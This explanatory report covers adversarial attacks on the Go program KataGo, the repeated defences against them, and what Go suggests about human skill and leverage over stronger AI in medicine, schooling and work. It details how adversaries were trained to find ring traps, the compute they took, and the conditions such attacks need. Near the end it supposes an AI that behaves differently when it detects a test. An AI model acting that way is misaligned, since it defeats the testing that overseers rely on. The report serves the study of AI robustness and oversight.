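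To test whether the defence also holds against an attacker who hasn't seen it develop, the team trained two new adversaries against only the final network. Both rediscovered rings. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits.

The adversary with 81% uses a particularly odd trap. It leaves many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them at once, and induces KataGo to build its ring out of bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two points. It is normally a very safe link, because if the opponent plays on one of those points, the player can connect at the other. At the end, the adversary threatens one of the joints. KataGo connects, which uses up a liberty the ring needed, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing almost any of the exposed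 stones.

The last adversary of the nine rounds shows that the network was still far from safe when it searched more, even though the two fresh adversaries failed at 4,096 visits. Training an attacker is unpredictable. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An adversary that fails may just have got stuck in training, so its failure is weak evidence that no attack exists.

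Learning to stop known attacks took much less computation than finding new ones. The nine defence phases used 282 processor-days in total, while the nine attack phases used 5,114, about 18 times as much. The researchers used up their computing budget while they could still find new attacks. The final network was also slightly weaker at normal Go. The 2022 network it came from won 66% of the games between them at 4,096 visits, although both were far above human level.

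### A different kind of network

If KataGo misses the danger because its network passes information from neighbour to neighbour, a different design might avoid the problem. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, every part of the board can use information from every other part within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues used a 16-layer transformer for the professional-strength program that Pelrine beat by hand, and trained it by self-play for 563 processor-days.

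The original adversary, which had never played the transformer program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 processor-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. It again captured rings, this time on crowded boards with a small group inside the ring. The same attack also beat a small convolutional program trained for comparison, so it doesn't exploit a weakness specific to transformers.

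Convolution is therefore not the only cause, and Wu's explanation needs to cover more than neighbours. A transformer can also learn a shortcut that fails on rings, if almost nothing in its training penalises it. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, suggests the cause is self-play or something in the strategy of Go itself. The program was still vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board, where a ring should be easier to follow, and it misjudged the 11 by 11 position described above, so the problem may not be that it had too few layers to follow a ring round the whole board.

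The network's design may still affect how severe the weakness is. Ju and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers, and on the same 24 games the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. Their mixed network also played better overall. But they tested it on recorded games from an attack on KataGo and didn't train a new adversary against it, and the other repairs also looked good before new adversaries were trained against them.

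### What the repairs achieved

The table shows how often each new attack beat the network it trained against. The cost column compares the attack's total training, including that of the earlier adversaries it started from, with the network's.

| Network under attack | Attack | Training cost, as share of the network's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
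| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary, bamboo joints | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
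| After nine rounds | Second fresh adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The 10% in the first row is lower than the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng's team estimates that KataGo's training took more compute. The 467% overstates how hard the transformer was to beat, because most of it is compute used to train the original adversary against KataGo, and the transformer program had very little training.

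Every defended KataGo did better at 4,096 visits than the undefended one. Later attacks also took more computation. The original adversary took 2,223 processor-days, and the ring attacks on the December 2023 and May 2024 networks took 4,476 and 3,671. But KataGo's own training had roughly doubled in the meantime, so the attacks took about as much computation relative to it as before.

Attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75% across the three networks that Wu had trained on ring positions. Better attackers explain at least part of this rise, so it doesn't show that the training made KataGo worse. Against the older December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the adversary with the larger ring won 35% of games, up from its predecessor's 27%. The later attackers also trained under settings closer to those of the test games, and the networks differed in design.

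Wu's repair did not weaken KataGo's ordinary play. The researchers estimate that, with 64 visits a move, the December 2023 and May 2024 networks were already stronger than the best human.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a stricter test, which they call human robustness. A program fails if, at some point in a game, a person of ordinary skill could take over for a few moves and reliably get a much better result. All the repaired programs fail, because an amateur would capture the group inside the ring or decline to give away two stones.

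A defence that merely makes attacks harder to carry out would fail this test, though it might satisfy someone who only wants KataGo to be safe in practice. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more practice against attacks would eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. The later results don't rule that out, since Wu devoted well under 1% of the training games to such practice, but they do show that the first year and a half of it wasn't enough.

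The researchers suggest several other defences. If attacks took less computation to find, a program could practise against many more of them. Training against a varied population of opponents, instead of copies of itself, might expose weaknesses like this one automatically. A program could also keep learning while it plays, so that an attacker would no longer face a program that stays the same. Nobody seems to have tried any of these on a Go program of KataGo's strength.

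### Where things stood in 2026

The May 2024 network is the newest one with a published test. KataGo's developers started releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng's team didn't attack them because it would have had to adapt its software first.

KataGo has changed a good deal since then. On 8 April 2026, KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network, contributed by outside developers. Judging by its name, it has 40 blocks of layers with 768 channels each, while the networks that Tseng's team attacked had 18 blocks and 384 channels. In August, KaTrain, a free program for studying with KataGo, moved to KataGo version 1.18.1. KataGo's software now supports transformers, which could help with rings, but the evidence from 2024 suggests they wouldn't remove the weakness by themselves.

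As of autumn 2026, no one seems to have published an attack on these newer networks or a proof that they are safe. The attacks of 2024 would probably do much worse against them, since KataGo has beaten every old attack after practising on it. A newly trained attack would probably still find some kind of ring that works, at least at moderate search, because that happened with every network anyone tested. Without trying, no one can say how much search would stop it or how much compute it would take to train.

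Players who review their games with KataGo will rarely notice any of this. If a large group does form a ring, they should count its liberties themselves before trusting the win rate.

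## What do the Go results show about competence and leverage in other fields?

Go shows that people can maintain and even improve their competence, meaning what they can do unaided, after machines overtake them, as players have over the last ten years. But players have had little leverage, meaning the power to check, correct or defeat a stronger system, and it has depended on help from another program. Both results owe a lot to conditions that Go met, and medicine, schools and ordinary workplaces meet only some of them.

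### Four abilities

People who ask what humans can still do against a superhuman program may be asking whether humans can play well unaided, match the program, judge whether its moves are sound, or defeat it through a weakness. The Go results differ for each of these four abilities.

Professional Go players still play well without AI help. Their opening moves improved once strong programs were free to download, and measurements of their later moves show no decline.

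Better play did not let human players match the program. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, played it three times, starting each game with a lead of about 18 points, and lost one.

How well people judge a program's moves is harder to assess, because nobody seems to have tested it directly. A commentator took AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol for an error, and for more than three years hardly anyone noticed that KataGo misjudged large rings. But once a ring is on the board, a player of modest strength can count its liberties and see that KataGo's estimate of 99% is wrong. People seem to judge a program well when they have an easy way to check it themselves, and badly when the reason for a move depends on the whole board. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had to find its moves, which is probably harder than judging a move they are shown. A direct test would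 show professionals a series of KataGo's moves, with some replaced by plausible mistakes, and count how many of the mistakes they caught.

The ability to beat the program by exploiting a weakness depends least on the other abilities. The adversary that beat KataGo loses to a novice. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo without a handicap, while Shin, a far stronger player, needed a two-stone handicap because he played ordinary Go. Pelrine still needed a good deal of skill, and he got the idea from a program.

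### What kept human skill alive

Professional Go players have strong reasons to stay good at something a machine does better. They must play every official game unaided, and the Korean association suspends players who cheat. Sponsors pay large prizes because spectators want to watch people. A player learns the result within hours and can use a free program to find each mistake the same evening.

| | Professional Go | Colonoscopy | School mathematics |
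|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance | Every official game | Only when the clinic turns the AI off | Supervised exams |
| Feedback | Result the same day, errors within minutes | Slow for a missed growth, which may surface years later | Marks and corrections |
| Free tools for study | KataGo, on any computer | Detection systems that work during the examination itself | Chatbots |
| Reward for unaided skill | Prizes and ranking | None in particular | Grades |
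| Ban on assistance | Yes, with suspensions | No, since AI may help the patient | In exams, hardly at home |

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell from Go which of them matter. The most important is probably that Go separates study from performance. Players use the program before and after a game, but they know they must play without it. In most jobs, people use the tool while they work, because an employer or a patient wants the best result and doesn't care who produced it. Until the tool failed, a rule that made people work unaided would look wasteful.

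### Endoscopists after routine AI use

The best-known case of apparent skill loss is in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the clinics then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

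Before the system arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The result is harder to interpret because the same clinics also found adenomas less often on the days they used AI, in 25.3% of 734 examinations compared with 28.4% earlier. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, they should have found adenomas at least as often with AI as they did before. Doctors may have stopped searching carefully, which could lower detection even with AI, or something unrelated to skill may have lowered the rate on all days.

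A heavier workload could explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested this explanation. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

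There are other reasons for caution. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. It also fell most in the two clinics where it had started highest, which the researchers say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back by chance.

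van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer to speak of skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the marks may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In the letter's view this becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the system is off or wrong. It recommends measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI turned off. That would give hospitals something like Go's unaided games. In a reply in the same issue, the Polish team described its study as hypothesis-generating.

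A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

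| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's figure of 0.69 lies outside that range, but the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it is more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, though it would still affect patients examined on days without AI.

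In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors did better with AI but kept little of the gain, a result often overlooked in the argument over deskilling. With an adjustment for which doctor did each examination, their odds after the AI was removed were almost the same as before, at 1.03. Some of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting gain. Go players, by contrast, improved at playing unaided. Part of the reason may be that a mark on the screen shows a doctor where a growth is during the examination, and nobody then reviews the recording to work out why the doctor missed it.

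### A mathematics tutor that gave away the answers

Researchers can run a cleaner experiment in schools, because they can decide at random which pupils get AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025.

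The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes in its instructions, and gave hints without revealing the answer.

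| Practised with | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The scores for the two AI groups are the average of the group with books plus the estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.2, so the true loss could be from about one point to ten. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores unchanged.

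The researchers think pupils used GPT Base as a crutch, and the message pupils sent it most often was "What is the answer?" It gave the right answer to only 51% of the practice problems. If it had simply taught pupils its mistakes, they should have done worst on exam problems whose practice version it usually got wrong, but the researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, by far the most common kind. Pupils with GPT Base didn't believe they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam.

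The blog post *AI in Education Research* (2024) accepts that the study was well designed but questions its premise and conclusions. An exam without AI may not be the right measure for pupils who will always have AI. Bastani and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that people need the underlying skill to notice when a program is wrong. The exam also came straight after practice, so it can't show what pupils remember months later. The experiment used an old model, too. A program that was nearly always right would mislead fewer pupils but might tempt more of them to copy.

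Later evidence is mixed. According to FutureEd, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which has not been peer reviewed, also found that pupils who used AI learned less. In another trial, students had one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in class, with the order reversed for half the group. The reported learning gains were more than twice as large with the tutor. The re-analysis *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* considers the trial's design solid but criticises its statistics.

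KataGo works more like GPT Base than GPT Tutor, because it shows the best move at once. Professionals learned from it anyway. They already knew the game very well, they studied the program's moves to find the reasons behind them, and their income depended on playing without it. A child who starts out with the blue spot has none of these advantages. The Turkish result therefore somewhat supports the dojo teacher Ryu Dong-wan's worry about pupils who rely on AI too early.

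### Does a person add anything to a much stronger system?

Even people who keep their skill may not be able to improve on a stronger system's answers. Suppose a system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $f$ of the right ones. The two together do better than the system alone only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f$$

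If a system is wrong 8% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors, the reviewer helps only if they spoil fewer than about 4.3% of the right answers. If the system is wrong one time in 1,000, that limit falls to about one right answer in 2,000. As the system gets stronger, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and has to be more reluctant to overrule it.

Doctors in one trial fell far short of this ideal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently missed most of what it could have given them, whether because they asked it poorly or because they preferred their own view. This was only one trial, and real patients would be a harder test than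 written cases for both the doctors and the model.

Doctors can also trust a system too much. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and another in which faulty advice misled even doctors trained in using AI.

Results are better for narrow tasks such as reading X-ray images. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading work by 44%, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more frequent. AI clearly helped the radiologists, but the trial can't show how much they added because no group had its images read by AI alone.

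The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many tested people with little expertise, so the average may not apply to professionals.

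Supporters of human-machine teams often cite a 2005 online chess tournament, but it doesn't show that a person would still help today's much stronger engines. Players could use any help they liked, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later credited the amateurs' skill in managing the machines. But the engines of 2005 still made mistakes that an attentive person could find by comparing their moves.

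A human partner would add almost nothing to KataGo in an ordinary game, where large, vulnerable rings hardly ever appear. Against Pelrine, the same partner could have saved the game by telling KataGo to defend its ring. When somebody is looking for a system's weaknesses, a human check is therefore worth much more than the system's average performance would suggest.

### What the exploit needed

The attack on KataGo worked under conditions that unusually favored the attacker. The table compares those conditions with the ones someone would face when looking for a weakness in an AI that does real work, such as approving payments or running a network.

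| What the attack needed | How Go supplied it | For an AI at work in the world |
|---|---|---|
| A copy to test | KataGo is a free download | Holds for systems that anyone can download or query, but not for one that a company keeps to itself |
| A victim that doesn't change | The network stayed frozen | Often holds between updates |
| Unlimited trials | Private games at no cost beyond computing | Holds in a simulation, while a failed attempt on the real system may be costly and give a warning |
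| A clear victory | The score at the end of the game | Often fails, because people may dispute the result or learn it years later |
| Much computing | About 2,223 processor-days, at most 14% of KataGo's training | Possible for a government or rival developer if the share is similar, but beyond most users |

Wang and colleagues argue that the first two conditions are common, because companies often release a trained model and don't change its weights afterward. An exact copy isn't always necessary, since the attack also worked against other Go programs, though these had learned in much the same way as KataGo.

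If a company uses AI to approve invoices, a fraudster can send in small false ones and see which get paid. The results are clear and the system stays the same for a while, but each attempt risks discovery. The company's auditors are much better placed, because they can run a copy of the system and test a million invented invoices without paying any of them. So the system's owner has the most leverage, if they look for its weaknesses before relying on it.

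The adversary's success also depended on KataGo playing the same way in test games as in matches. What it learned in private therefore still worked in public. An AI that behaved differently when it detected a test would remove that advantage.

### How much room does an uneven machine leave?

Those who expect people to keep some leverage can point out that KataGo should have been a hard target, which is why Wang and colleagues chose it. It plays far above human level, looks ahead before every move, and learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win. Systems that do broader work have usually had no such training. People could also understand KataGo's mistake. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its writer had been certain that programs like KataGo had properly learned basic ideas such as liberties and living groups, but concludes that they had learned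 something similar that fails under attack. If a system's ideas differ from ours in places like this, people who know the subject will sometimes see errors that the system misses.

Someone who needed to stop a dangerous system quickly couldn't count on knowing a weakness to exploit. Wang and colleagues note that self-play training tends to remove the easily found weaknesses, leaving ones that are hard to find. The players who studied with KataGo had not found the ring attack. Once the weakness was public, Wu's training stopped the original attack within months.

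The forum post's author asked whether KataGo had one or two faults that practice would remove, or so many that someone could always find a new attack. The later repairs suggest something in between, since researchers kept finding new attacks, but nearly all were variations on the ring. This is one deep fault, and we can infer little from it about how many others there are.

The Go results are much stronger evidence that very strong systems have exploitable weaknesses than that people will find them in time. Finding and understanding this weakness took computing power and a frozen copy of the Go AI to train an adversary against. It also took people who understood the game, because the training run produced only win rates and game records, and Pelrine worked out the adversary's plan from those records. A field that let its human skill fade could still train an adversary against its AI, but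 it might have nobody left who could explain what the adversary had found.
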